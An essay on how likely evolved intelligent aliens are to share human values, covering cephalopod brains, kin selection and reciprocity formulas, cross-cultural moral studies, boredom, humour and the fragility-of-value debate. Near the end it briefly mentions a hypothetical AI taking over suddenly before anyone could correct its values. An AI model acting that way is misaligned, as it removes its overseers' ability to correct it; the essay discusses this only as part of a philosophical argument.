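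In a study of 79 cephalopod species, those that live on or near the seafloor, where food is more plentiful and varied than in open water, had larger brains for their body size. This association was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Species that live in groups did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and may have had smaller ones, though the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The sample covers only about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and large brains may have allowed some species to move into richer habitats, rather than evolving because of them. Even so, the results suggest that large brains can accompany a search for food among rocks and predators without group living.

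An intelligent species descended from animals like these would share some broad human values. It would presumably dislike injury and enjoy eating, and it might like novelty if it still played. But nothing in its past would have led it to love its children or miss its friends.

Such a species may well be unable to build a civilisation, because each octopus has to learn nearly everything afresh. To pass techniques on, octopuses would have to stop eating one another and live long enough to meet the next generation, and they would then no longer be solitary. Similarly, in Muthukrishna's model, solitary learners can evolve large brains, but knowledge grows at a runaway rate only among animals that learn from each other. The octopus is therefore strong evidence against a link between intelligence and social values, but much weaker evidence against one between technology and social values.

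Ants and bees, by contrast, cooperate on a scale that few vertebrates match, without much intelligence in the individual insect. Their colonies consist of close relatives who divide up the work. An ant doesn't have to keep track of which others have returned her help, and because each insect may need to do only part of the work, cooperation might even allow smaller brains. Basava and colleagues report that tests of the social brain hypothesis in insects have given inconsistent results.

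So "social" covers very different ways of life. If colonies of this kind ever gave rise to a civilisation, its members might put the colony first and care little about any individual. Charles Darwin imagined something similar in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough, but that its conscience might approve of very different things from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

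Darwin's contemporary Frances Power Cobbe objected that such a theory is incompatible with a universal and unchanging morality (Fieser 2001, *Evolution and Ethics*). But Darwin's claim is about what the bees would believe, and they might believe it even if a universal morality exists and they are wrong about it.

### The capacity for ethics and its content

Darwin's imagined bees have a conscience, as we do, but feel obliged to do things we consider wrong. The biologist Francisco Ayala (2014), in *Evolution and Value*, likewise separated the ability to make moral judgments from the particular judgments people make. He compared this to language. Humans evolved the ability to speak, but whether they speak Spanish or Chinese depends on history. In his view, humans also evolved the capacity for ethics, through their intelligence, but got their moral codes from culture.

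Ayala thought the capacity for ethics requires three abilities. A creature must be able to foresee the consequences of its actions, judge some of those consequences better than others, and choose between courses of action. Pulling a trigger, for example, is open to moral judgment only if the person knew that the bullet would kill and could have refrained. Ayala traced foresight to toolmaking, because someone who makes a knife has to think ahead to the cutting. He thought judging consequences requires abstraction, because we can compare particular acts only by seeing them as members of a class.

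In *The Biological Roots of Morality*, Ayala called these abilities "necessary, and jointly sufficient" for ethical behaviour. If they were enough, every technological species would make moral judgments, because it could hardly build anything without foresight, abstraction and choice.

That seems too strong. A solitary hunter could plan an ambush days ahead, compare several places for it and pick the best. It would have all three abilities, as the paperclip maximiser does. It might think an ambush was stupid, but none of this suggests that it could think an ambush was morally wrong. Abstraction helps a creature apply a standard consistently to many cases, but the standard has to come from somewhere else. A moral standard seems to need some concern for how one's acts affect others, or at least for what others will accept. A creature without any such concern could reason for a very long time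 without acquiring a moral standard.

The infants Hrdy and Burkart describe, who had to please several carers, would have had the beginnings of that concern. So whether an intelligent species has a capacity for ethics may depend on how its intelligence evolved, a possibility Ayala's argument doesn't allow for.

His claim that reasoning and biology don't settle the content of moral codes is better supported. People have disagreed about abortion and killing in war. South Africa enforced apartheid for decades and then abandoned it, and attitudes to homosexuality in many countries have changed within a lifetime. Genes can't have changed that fast. Since all these people belonged to one species with one evolutionary history, even a perfect rerun of human evolution up to the first cities might lead to moral codes we would find abhorrent.

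But Ayala was writing about the standards by which people judge conduct, which are only some of the things people value for their own sake. Two societies that disagree about when killing is permissible may love their children equally. He also accepted that some norms, such as those against killing and stealing, may be universal in outline, and that no moral code can last long if it runs directly against human biology. His argument therefore lowers the probability of values that match ours in detail, including our particular moral codes, much more than the probability of values that match ours broadly. In the analogy with language, a second human history would probably produce grammar but almost certainly not Spanish.

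Reasoning may still change what a creature values once it cares about something. Ayala mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people throughout history have gradually given the interests of more and more beings the same weight as their own. Someone who cares about her neighbours can ask why people in the next valley should matter less. The solitary hunter cares about nobody, so the question wouldn't arise for it.

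### How much the route matters

A species could become intelligent in more than one way, so P(V | I) is an average over the possible routes, weighted by how often intelligent species take each one:

P(V | I) = Σ P(route | I) × P(V | route and I).

Suppose that V is a single broad value, caring about at least some individuals who are not relatives, and that there are only two routes. If 80 per cent of intelligent species take a social route and half of those have the value, while 5 per cent of those on a solitary route have it, then

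0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.41,

or 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how dependence between intelligence and values would work. Suppose the same rates of caring held among animals in general, and only one species in ten was social. Then 9.5 per cent of all species would care about non-relatives. The figure for intelligent species would be more than four times as high, although in this example intelligence did nothing to make anyone care. It also wouldn't matter how many hard steps lie on the way to intelligence, because P(V | I) takes intelligence as given.

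The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the figure for solitary species at 5 per cent and varies the other two.

| Intelligent species on a social route | If 20% of them care about non-relatives | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 19% | 48% | 76% |

Someone who thinks of intelligence as cleverness, such as that of octopuses, might choose one of the upper rows. The lower rows are more plausible for technological intelligence, because techniques have to pass from one individual to another.

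Choosing a column is harder. If shared childcare is the usual way to support a large brain, a high figure is reasonable, though the marmosets' kindness to their own families doesn't establish it. If rivalry within groups is enough to produce intelligence, the typical intelligent species might be more like a bonobo, and *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* found no sign of helping in either of two tests. The choice of column also matters more over the plausible range. In the lower rows, raising the figure for a social route from 80 to 95 per cent adds at most 11 points, while moving from the left-hand column to the right-hand one adds at least 48.

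## Which values would evolution repeat, and which are peculiar to our history?

Caring about people who are not relatives is only one human value, and others may be much more or much less common among intelligent species. Someone in the 2009 thread, apparently Yudkowsky himself, estimated how likely an evolved alien species would be to have three of them. He rated the probability as high for something like pleasure and pain, medium for human-like boredom, and low for a sense of humour. He gave a short reason for each of the first two ratings but none for the third.

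Wei Dai, another commenter, sorted values by the kind of creature likely to hold them. He expected anything under evolutionary competition to value survival, reproduction and its family or tribe, and anything that reproduces sexually to value beauty, status and sex. He attributed the taste for salt and sugar to the environment our ancestors happened to live in, and devotion to particular religions partly to random drift.

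This approach is useful because it ties each value to a cause. A value may be rare because few intelligent species face the pressure that produced it in us. It may also be rare if nearly all of them face that pressure but other values would work just as well.

### Pleasure, pain and survival

The grade was high because natural selection can arrive at reinforcement learning more easily than at consequentialism. In reinforcement learning, an animal repeats what has brought rewards and avoids what has brought punishments. Consequentialism here means predicting the results of each possible action and choosing the action whose results are best, which takes a fairly good model of the world. The sea slug *Aplysia* can learn from rewards with only about 20,000 neurons.

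Any evolved learner also needs some signal of this kind. Evolution selects behaviour by how many offspring an animal leaves, but that result comes too late for the animal to learn from it. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen treats pain as a fast inner signal that stands in for this slow outer test. Pain can mislead, but lineages in which it misleads too badly die out. It is also hard to replace. Children born unable to feel pain often burn themselves or walk on broken bones, even though adults have told them what is dangerous.

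Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) contrast learning with fixed traits, which are the same in every individual, and with innate switches that respond to a cue. An animal whose surroundings hardly change may do well enough with these, without learning. But no species could build a civilisation without learning a great deal, so the high grade seems right for intelligent species, even if it would be too high for living things in general.

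The grade is for having pain-like signals at all, and what triggers them can vary. Naked mole-rats, which live in crowded burrows full of carbon dioxide, show no sign of pain when acid touches their skin. The word "analogues" in the original comment also leaves open whether an alien would feel anything. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks it more likely than not that few advanced alien species are conscious, though he says he is very unsure. If he is right, many aliens could have signals that serve the same function as pain without the suffering that makes pain matter to us.

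The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list in a passage that appears in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014). He would not find it very surprising if a random intelligent alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predation, sex or offspring. This is a safe prediction, partly because "related to" is so broad. A motive related to predation could be a fear of being eaten or a love of hunting.

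Even the desire to stay alive depends on whether survival helps reproduction. A male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and the males she eats father more offspring on average than those that escape. An intelligent species would probably value survival more consistently, because its young take a long time to raise and its knowledge takes a long time to acquire, though a parent that had finished both might not mind dying.

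### When helping others pays

Bostrom added that a social species might also have motives related to cooperation, such as loyalty to its group and resentment of free riders. Mathematical models give reason to expect these motives. Suppose that an act reduces the expected offspring of the animal that performs it by c and increases another animal's by b. Biologists have found several conditions under which natural selection favours helping despite this loss, and Martin Nowak collected them in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006).

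The oldest of these rules covers kin selection, which is selection for helping relatives. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that two animals share a given gene because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene for helping relatives loses c through the helper but gains b with probability r through the recipient, so it spreads when rb > c, or

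r > c/b.

Direct reciprocity can support helping between animals that are not related, if they meet repeatedly. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two will meet again, so that they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. If each always helps the other, each earns b − c per meeting. An animal that takes help and never returns it earns b the first time and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. Returning help is therefore the better policy when

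(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to w > c/b.

In indirect reciprocity, animals help those who have helped others, so the same two animals never need to meet twice. Let q be the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation, and suppose everyone helps a stranger unless they know the stranger is a cheat. A helper then earns b − c from giving once and receiving once. A cheat gives nothing and receives help only from those who don't know its reputation, so it earns b(1 − q). Helping earns more than cheating when q > c/b.

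Suppose that sharing a meal lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises a hungry companion's by 3. Then c/b is 1/3 in all three cases. Selection favours feeding a full sibling, whose relatedness is 1/2, but not a half-sibling, whose relatedness is 1/4, unless some other factor also favours sharing. It can favour feeding an unrelated companion if the chance of meeting again, or the chance that others will know who shared and who didn't, is greater than 1/3. Vampire bats come close to this example. A bat that fails to feed for two or three nights may starve, and well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones that have fed them before.

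These inequalities apply to any species, on Earth or elsewhere, whose behaviour is heritable and whose members either live near relatives or meet again and can remember what happened. That is good evidence that animals in many social species would evolve to help one another.

Some of them might not, because where nobody returns help, a lone helper loses c and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is stable too. The usual answer is that helpers don't meet others at random. A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* takes this point from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread geographically, so an animal's neighbours tend to behave as it does, and even a fairly uncooperative world can contain patches of helpers.

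A small amount of clustering can be enough. Keep c at 1 and b at 3, and let w be 0.9, so that pairs meet ten times on average. Two animals that return help earn 20 each. One that meets a cheat loses 1 and then stops helping. If such animals are rare but meet each other with probability k, they do better than the cheats around them, who earn almost nothing, when

20k − (1 − k) > 0,

or when k is more than 1/21, about 5 per cent. So the step from universal refusal to reciprocity isn't necessarily hard, at least among animals that can recognise and remember each other.

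### From helping to caring

All of this concerns behaviour and leaves open what, if anything, the helper wants. When food runs out, the single-celled amoebae of one slime mould gather into a body, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest to where they can disperse. Kin selection explains this behaviour even though the amoebae have no brains or motives. In an animal with a brain, the same helpful act could come from love, a sense of duty, fear of punishment or a calculation about the future.

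Soares emphasizes this gap in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He is arguing against the hope that training an artificial intelligence among other agents would make it kind, but his first two points concern how humans became kind, so they also apply to aliens. He says kindness helped our ancestors reproduce, presumably by making it easier for them to form alliances and trust each other. Adopting some of another's goals is one way to get that benefit. Others include having a reputation for honesty, having a mind that others can easily read, and merging completely with potential allies.

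His second point is that even minds that take on each other's goals could do so in very different ways. They might differ in how much of another's goals they adopt, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice and what turns tolerance into friendship. He argues that if these details were different, the result may be something humans would not recognise as niceness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* he puts it more briefly: "Niceness is not particularly canonical".

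The best evidence on the other side, which Soares also describes, is that people without any concern for others have not taken over the population, as they should have long ago if pretending to care worked as well as caring. People are fairly good at detecting those who want to make deals with them but don't care about them, and such people do worse as a result. Where others can tell the difference, being trustworthy may be the simplest way to gain trust. How far this extends to other species depends on how well their members can judge each other's motives.

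Readers who replied to the post mostly objected that it went too far. One agreed that friendliness will not happen by default but said it does have an "attractor basin", a range of starting points from which a mind would tend to develop towards it. Another said niceness is natural because it occurs often and reliably in nature, so the title should have been "Niceness is contingent".

The second reply seems right about the word, and it points to a difference between the machines Soares discusses and evolved species. He suspects that people feel each other's pain because they use the same mental machinery to model others as to model themselves. A machine built differently might not do this. But members of any social species resemble each other, so they could all use the same shortcut. Merging with an ally might be possible for software but hardly for animals. His arguments therefore show that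 kindness could take many forms among evolved species, but they are weaker grounds for thinking that most such species would have none.

### Sixty societies, one species

If cooperation shaped human morals, people everywhere should approve of it. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, tested this prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They used the theory of cooperation to derive seven kinds of behaviour that people should consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages that described any of these behaviours as morally good or bad.

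They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work in *Moral universals* (2024). They replaced hand-coding with a computer count of words associated with each of the seven behaviours, using accounts of another 196 societies. Again, most of the seven appeared in most societies in every region, with small differences between regions and ways of getting food. A word count can show that people discuss property when they discuss morals, but it is a cruder measure of whether they approve of respecting it, so the evidence of near-unanimous approval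 still comes mainly from the first study.

Both studies looked for seven behaviours chosen in advance from the theory, so they could not show how much of morality, such as rules about food or sex, lies outside those seven. Approving of all seven also does not settle what people should do when two of them conflict, for example when a relative has stolen from a neighbour.

The studies are good evidence that humans share a broad outline of cooperative morals, but weak evidence about other species. All 256 societies belong to one species with one evolutionary history, so they are not independent cases of evolution producing values.

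Statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations resemble each other with correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about the wider population as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Suppose that half of all the variation in morals among intelligent species is variation between one species and another, so that ρ is 0.5. Then the original 60 societies are worth 1.97 independent observations, and 256 are worth 1.99. More human societies could never bring the total above 2. The value of ρ is a guess, but a higher one would make the total lower still.

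The theory behind the studies may still apply to other species. If people approve of returning favours because reciprocity is beneficial wherever partners meet again, other species whose members meet repeatedly might come to approve of it too. But that conclusion would rest mainly on the inequalities and evidence from other animals, rather than on the studies.

### Bees, chimpanzees and bonobos

Kin selection is a good candidate for a pressure that operates everywhere, yet it can produce values that humans would find appalling. Darwin suggested that if humans were raised like hive-bees, sisters would kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The philosopher Sharon Street later used this passage in an argument about whether evolved moral beliefs could be true.

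Bees show how much can depend on a detail. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so worker bees can lay eggs that become males even though they don't mate. A worker's relatedness to a brother, a son of the queen, is 1/4. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4m),

where m is the number of males that the queen mated with, if each fathered an equal share of the workers. With one mate this comes to 3/8, so a worker does more for her genes by letting other workers breed than by raising the queen's sons. With twelve mates it comes to about 0.15, and the advantage reverses. Honeybee queens mate with about a dozen males, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. If bees had moral opinions, their view of whether a sister has a right to children might turn on how often their mother had mated.

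Chimpanzees and bonobos are harder to dismiss than insects, which may be too different from any likely builder of a civilisation to tell us much. The two species are our closest living relatives, equally close to us, and their lineages separated only one or two million years ago. Male chimpanzees dominate females and patrol the borders of their territory, and groups of them sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities. Female bonobos form alliances that can dominate males, and neighbouring groups often mix peacefully, groom each other and share food.

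In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) counted 152 killings that researchers had observed, inferred or suspected across 18 chimpanzee communities. They found one suspected killing across four bonobo communities, although researchers had watched bonobos for much less time. But in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) reported that male bonobos attacked other males about three times as often as male chimpanzees did, though rarely in gangs. Bonobos also did not help a companion in either of the tests described earlier.

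A common explanation for the difference is that bonobos live south of the Congo River, where there are no gorillas to compete with them for the leafy plants on the forest floor. With more to eat along the way, females could travel together and form alliances, and aggressive males lost some of their advantage. This explanation is unproven, but if it is correct, the absence of gorillas south of the river helped shape how bonobos treat strangers.

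Both sides of the argument about contingency can use the bonobo example. Where the river ran and which apes crossed it were accidents. But once the ancestors of bonobos were on the southern side, their greater tolerance may have been a predictable result of having more food, and the same thing might happen on another planet where there is enough food for females to stay together. The example shows that a small change in circumstances can alter social values within a million years or two, but not that those values are random.

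### Concern for strangers

Humans share some traits with both apes. They kill members of other groups in wars, and they send money to people they will never meet. The giving is harder to explain, since the recipients are not relatives, can't repay the gift and often don't know who gave it.

Soares has suggested that wide concern needed three circumstances together, which he labels sociality, stupidity and speed. Our ancestors' success depended on more than their close relatives, so they benefited from caring about others. They could not calculate how much each encounter would help them reproduce, so they evolved a general concern rather than an exact one. Natural selection then had too little time to narrow that concern by removing the cases where it didn't help. Soares does not know how often all three circumstances occur together in the history of an intelligent species. He tentatively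 guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly, and would kill us if we were weaker, while fewer would be friendly.

Each of these circumstances may be fairly common among species that build civilisations. Sociality is fairly common among them if technology depends on learning from others. Limited calculation is likely too, because no animal brain can work out the reproductive value of every favour. But a species could make up for this with crude rules, such as ignoring anyone with an unfamiliar smell.

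We can roughly check the condition about time. A gene for narrower concern that gave its carriers a 1 per cent advantage would take about 900 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. At 25 years a generation, that is about 23,000 years, roughly twice as long as people have farmed. Culture and technology change much faster than genes, so other species might also develop large societies and then space travel before selection had narrowed their concern. This argument covers only the period since people began to deal with large numbers of strangers. Any generosity to outsiders that people already had by then had survived selection for much longer, so it probably did not reduce their survival or reproduction much.

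The weak point is whether social life tends to produce concern for strangers at all. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated the evolution of small groups in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their model, neither generosity to one's own group nor hostility to outsiders did well alone, but the two could evolve together because groups of people with both traits won wars. If humans came to make sacrifices for non-relatives in this way, the concern that evolved stopped at the edge of the group. Concern for strangers would have come later and owed much to trade, religion and argument, and a different species might not have developed it.

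### Boredom

Yudkowsky would probably rank sympathy and boredom together. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would make the future worst. He thought people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. He also wrote that evolved aliens "might, or might not" acquire roughly our kind of boredom, which fits the medium grade.

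That grade was given because many kinds of nervous systems adjust to what stays the same. Even *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, contracts when touched and stops responding if the touch is repeated. But responding less to an old stimulus isn't the same as wanting new ones. The grade also took into account the further step by which people turn that adjustment into something they value, a result described in the comment as "fragile but not impossible".

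Some other animals do seem to want stimulation. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason (2012) kept half their mink in bare cages and gave the other half extra space and objects to play with. The mink in bare cages approached new things faster, even things mink usually avoid, such as puffs of air. We would expect this of bored animals, whereas depressed ones should have lost interest and anxious ones should have kept away.

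A commenter on *Value is Fragile* proposed looking at which animals get bored. He noticed that the animals that seem to get bored, such as parrots, dogs, cats and humans, tend to live longer, have bigger brains and fewer offspring, and cope with more varied surroundings than spiders, sea urchins and most fish. He argued that such animals have to learn, and that learners need boredom. His evidence was thin, because he mostly took sitting still as a sign of not minding monotony. But a technological species would probably have the traits he listed, and the mink fit his pattern reasonably well.

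Yudkowsky's argument that exploring does not require a taste for novelty is weaker for evolved animals than for ideal optimisers. A brain that can't work out the value of new information may need to enjoy getting it, just as an animal that can't calculate the return on a favour may need to care about those it helps. An intelligent species is therefore fairly likely to have some liking for novelty, and the probability is perhaps higher than medium.

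How much novelty a species would want, and what kind, is much less predictable. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would happily play the best level of their best video game forever, and others who would find the same level new if its pixels were a slightly different shade. A species more easily bored than we are might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at another. He thought two civilisations could enjoy visiting each other only if their versions of boredom were similar enough.

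Hanson doubted that even humans share the appetite for learning new things that Yudkowsky described. He replied that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car or a promotion for the status it brings rather than to learn anything. If he is right, Yudkowsky's description is partly one person's idea of human nature, and an alien species could differ from it and still resemble many people.

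### Humour and other particular tastes

Humour received the lowest grade, but Wei Dai thought it likely, along with music, art and literature, in any intelligent species that reproduces sexually. The answer depends on what humour is for. If it evolved because people prefer mates who make them laugh, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued, the pressure behind it is very general, since other animals also choose mates by their displays. But almost anything can serve as a display. Male satin bowerbirds, for example, decorate their bowers with blue objects, and the females care about the decorations. An alien species may well have a display that serves the same purpose in courtship as jokes do, without having jokes.

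Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams proposed a more specific function in *Inside Jokes* (2011). A mind that has to think quickly makes many assumptions without noticing, and some are wrong. On their account, amusement is the pleasure that rewards us for catching such a mistake, and jokes exploit it as sweets exploit the taste for sugar. Any intelligent species would need to catch its mistakes, so if they are right, humour is more probable than its low grade implies. But the reward could also be relief or satisfaction, without laughter.

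Chimpanzees and other great apes laugh when tickled, and rats make high-pitched chirps. These sounds seem to go with play, and they show that laughter evolved long ago in mammals. Finding something funny probably requires more than that, and nobody has shown that a species outside the apes does it. Without a clear case of humour evolving independently, a low grade is reasonable for humour in any detailed sense, though the grade reflects our ignorance as much as the evidence.

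Evolution has repeated the liking for sugar where sugar was worth eating, so not every particular taste is improbable. Wei Dai treated this liking as an accident of our ancestors' environment, and cats, which eat meat and cannot taste sweetness, seem to support him. They lost a working copy of one of the genes involved in tasting it. The ancestors of birds lost the same gene, but hummingbirds, which live on nectar, later regained the ability to taste sugar by modifying a receptor that detects savoury flavours. Songbirds modified the same receptor separately.

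Romantic love may be similar. About nine in ten bird species form pairs, probably because their young often need two parents, while fewer than one in ten mammal species do. Chimpanzees and bonobos don't, so either our attachment to a partner evolved after our lineage split from theirs, or their lineage lost it. An intelligent species whose young need a lot of care might well form lasting pairs. Or it might raise its young with a group of helpers, as marmosets do, and regard an exclusive attachment to one adult as selfish.

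A species could have most of these values and still be very unlike us. One commenter in 2009 mentioned the Kzinti, aliens from Larry Niven's science fiction. They explore and build technology as people do, but their ideal world includes duels to the death and females without human-level minds. The table therefore treats each value separately, and its last column gives the best reason to doubt that the value is general.

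| Value | Pressure behind it | How general the pressure is | Best counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking pleasure and avoiding pain | Learning what is harmful before it kills | Very general among animals that learn | Naked mole-rats show no pain from acid |
| Staying alive | Survivors can go on reproducing or helping their young | Very general until reproduction is complete | Male redback spiders offer themselves as food |
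| Love of offspring | Young that grow slowly and need help | General among species with few, costly young | Sea turtles bury their eggs and leave |
| Loyalty to relatives | Kin selection, when r > c/b | Wherever relatives live close together | Sand tiger sharks eat their siblings in the womb |
| Returning favours | Reciprocity, when w or q > c/b | Animals that meet again, or know reputations, and remember | Ants cooperate on a large scale without it |
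| Concern for strangers | Dependence on non-relatives, limited calculation and little time for selection to narrow it | Uncertain, perhaps common in technological species | Chimpanzees kill their neighbours |
| Desire for novelty | The need to keep learning in changing surroundings | Probably common among long-lived learners | Many people are content with a winning routine |
| Lasting romantic love | Young that need two parents | Common in birds, uncommon in mammals | Chimpanzees and bonobos form no pairs |
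| Liking sweetness | Sugar as a source of energy | Animals that eat fruit or nectar | Cats cannot taste it |
| Humour | Disputed: courtship, play or catching mistakes | Unknown | Crows are clever and playful, but nobody has shown that they joke |

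## What number can be put on human-like values?

The 2009 thread graded three values in words: high for pleasure and pain, medium for boredom and low for humour. For illustration, let these grades stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the three values arise independently, an intelligent species has the first two with probability

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

and all three with probability

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

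Adding humour to the description of "human-like" lowers the chance from nearly even to about one in 22, although nothing about the aliens has changed. So "terribly unlikely" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies how detailed the description is and whether the values are drawn from all possible goals or only from those that evolution tends to produce.

### How much detail?

The multiplication above assumes independence, which is doubtful for values that evolved together. Without that assumption, the probability of all three is

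P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where A, B and C stand for the three values in order. Dependence hardly affects the first two. Only 10 per cent of species lack A, so between 40 and 50 per cent must have both A and B. The figure for all three could be anything from zero to 0.1, the probability of humour alone. If species that seek novelty are also more inclined to joke, so that 18 per cent of those with A and B have humour, it is 0.081. Values can also get in each other's way, as shared childcare and lasting pairs might.

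Dependence matters much more with a longer list. If ten values each occur in half of all intelligent species, and are independent, about one species in a thousand has all ten. But the values might share a cause, such as a way of life in which the young learn from many adults. If half of intelligent species live that way and have each value with probability 0.9, while the rest have each with probability 0.1, each value still occurs in half of species, but 17 per cent of species have all ten.

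| A species counts as human-like if it has | Independent values | Values with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 17% |
| At least seven | 17% | 49% |
| At least five | 62% | 50% |

The shared cause lowers the figure in the last row by dividing species into those that resemble us in most ways and those that resemble us in hardly any, with few in between.

Humans also differ from one another, so a description of human values can't be so detailed that it excludes many humans. One commenter in 2009 compared each person's values to a fingerprint, and another said that a future built on other people's human values might still horrify him. The post *grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* suggests using "human values" to mean the part of our values that the great majority of people share because they share the same genes. A commenter there objected that human values conflict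 too much to form a coherent set. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to act on them, but less of one here, because an alien who felt torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger would be more like us for having the conflict.

### What distribution do the values come from?

The simplest choice is a uniform draw, in which every possible combination of values is equally probable. If a description settles k yes-or-no details, there are 2ᵏ combinations and only one matches, so the probability is

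1 / 2ᵏ.

Each bit of detail in a description of values halves the chance that a random draw would match it. Twenty bits bring the chance to about one in a million, and a hundred bits to about one in 10³⁰. If values came from such a draw, human-like values would be extremely unlikely under any detailed description.

But nobody can draw uniformly from all possible goals, because there are infinitely many and they can't all have the same positive probability. The entry *random utility function* gets round this by favouring simple goals. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the entry treats each one as a computer program. A program's probability falls by half with each extra bit in its shortest specification, so that, roughly,

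P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)),

where K(U) is the length of that specification in bits, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The entry adds that one might want to adjust the measure so that extremely simple programs don't take almost all of the probability. Another entry, *complexity of value*, claims that the things we want artificial intelligences to want are complicated in this same sense. If so, a goal drawn at random in this way will almost never be ours.

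*Value is Fragile* specified no such measure, and two commenters complained about the omission. One said that its central claim, that a future without human values would very probably be dull, was not properly defined. He said Yudkowsky would have to list the possible utility functions in some order and then claim that a random sample from the list would be dull. He conceded that this might be true if the list began with the shortest functions, but he didn't find it interesting. He thought the dull goals would be ones that a mind could finish, such as counting to ten and stopping.

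The other objection is more useful for Hanson's question. Yudkowsky had written about "the vast majority" of possible maximisers, and this commenter replied that any claim about a majority must weight the possibilities by a measure suited to evolution. If two mutations are equally likely to arise but one drives the other extinct, the winner should get far more weight. He also suggested that mutation might more easily produce a creature that keeps exploring than one that explores for a while and then stops.

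Even weak selection can move the odds far from 50:50. If two versions of a desire start out equally common, a 1 per cent advantage per generation makes one about 21,000 times as common as the other after a thousand generations. Where neither version has an advantage, as may be true of tastes for blue and red ornaments, the odds stay close to 50:50.

Both kinds of draw fit on one scale if we measure what each detail costs. A detail with probability p costs

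log₂(1/p)

bits. An even chance costs exactly one. At the illustrative figures, pleasure and pain cost 0.15 bits, boredom 1 and humour 3.3, for a total of about 4.5. Twenty independent details at 0.9 each would cost only 3 bits, so about 12 per cent of species would match all of them, compared with one in a million under the uniform draw.

A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty of getting a good future by chance to "big space, small target, poor aim". Evolution's aim is much better for some values than for others, whatever the size of the space and the target. Another commenter argued that evolution works only on creatures that can be destroyed, so all of them must have evolved to value protecting themselves. On this view, "our provincial little values" may be common on many planets. The reply was that a few recognisable values don't make a recognisable value system.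 Both the argument and the reply seem right, because they rely on descriptions of different lengths.

The evolutionary distribution is the relevant one for P(V | I), but no one has measured it, and biologists can study animals from only one planet.

### How close is close enough?

A checklist treats each value as present or absent, but another species might well have a slightly different version of a value. Whether we should count that version depends on how much the difference matters. The AI researcher Katja Grace discusses this question in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She was not convinced that a small error in describing human values would make a future worthless.

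Grace noticed that the usual illustrations involve someone writing down a definition of value and leaving out a whole item, such as boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns an imperfect concept of a face, but its output usually looks very much like one. She guessed that errors in values learned in a similar way would be less destructive than errors in values somebody had written down. The result might be a wonderful future that fell short of the best one imaginable. She also thought that part of the argument depended on an AI taking over suddenly, before anyone could correct its values.

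John Wentsworth replied that the argument doesn't depend on every small distance being fatal. He said that nobody knows which measure of distance to use, and that two sets of values that seem close in human terms may be far apart in the way another mind represents the world. Rohin Shah answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Wentsworth responded that a system can predict images very well even if its measure of similarity differs from people's, and that we wouldn't know how to check. They were partly addressing different questions, since Shah was predicting what would happen and Wentsworth wanted something he could verify.

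A later review of Grace's post proposed treating fragility as a measure of sensitivity. It asks how much the worth of the outcome changes when someone's motives change in a given way, while everything else about the world stays fixed. In the discussion that followed, Wentsworth sketched a toy model of this. Let U be the worth of a world by our standards, w* the best world, and dᵢ the size of a departure from it in direction i. Close to w*, if the directions are chosen suitably,

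U(w* + d) ≈ U(w*) − ½ Σ λᵢdᵢ²,

where λᵢ is larger for the things we care about more. If λ is 2 in one direction and 0.02 in another, a departure of one unit costs 1 in the first and only 0.01 in the second. "Slightly different" therefore says little until we know in what respect. Wentsworth warned that the model has many problems. One is that it holds only near the best world, so it can't show whether a larger departure would destroy everything.

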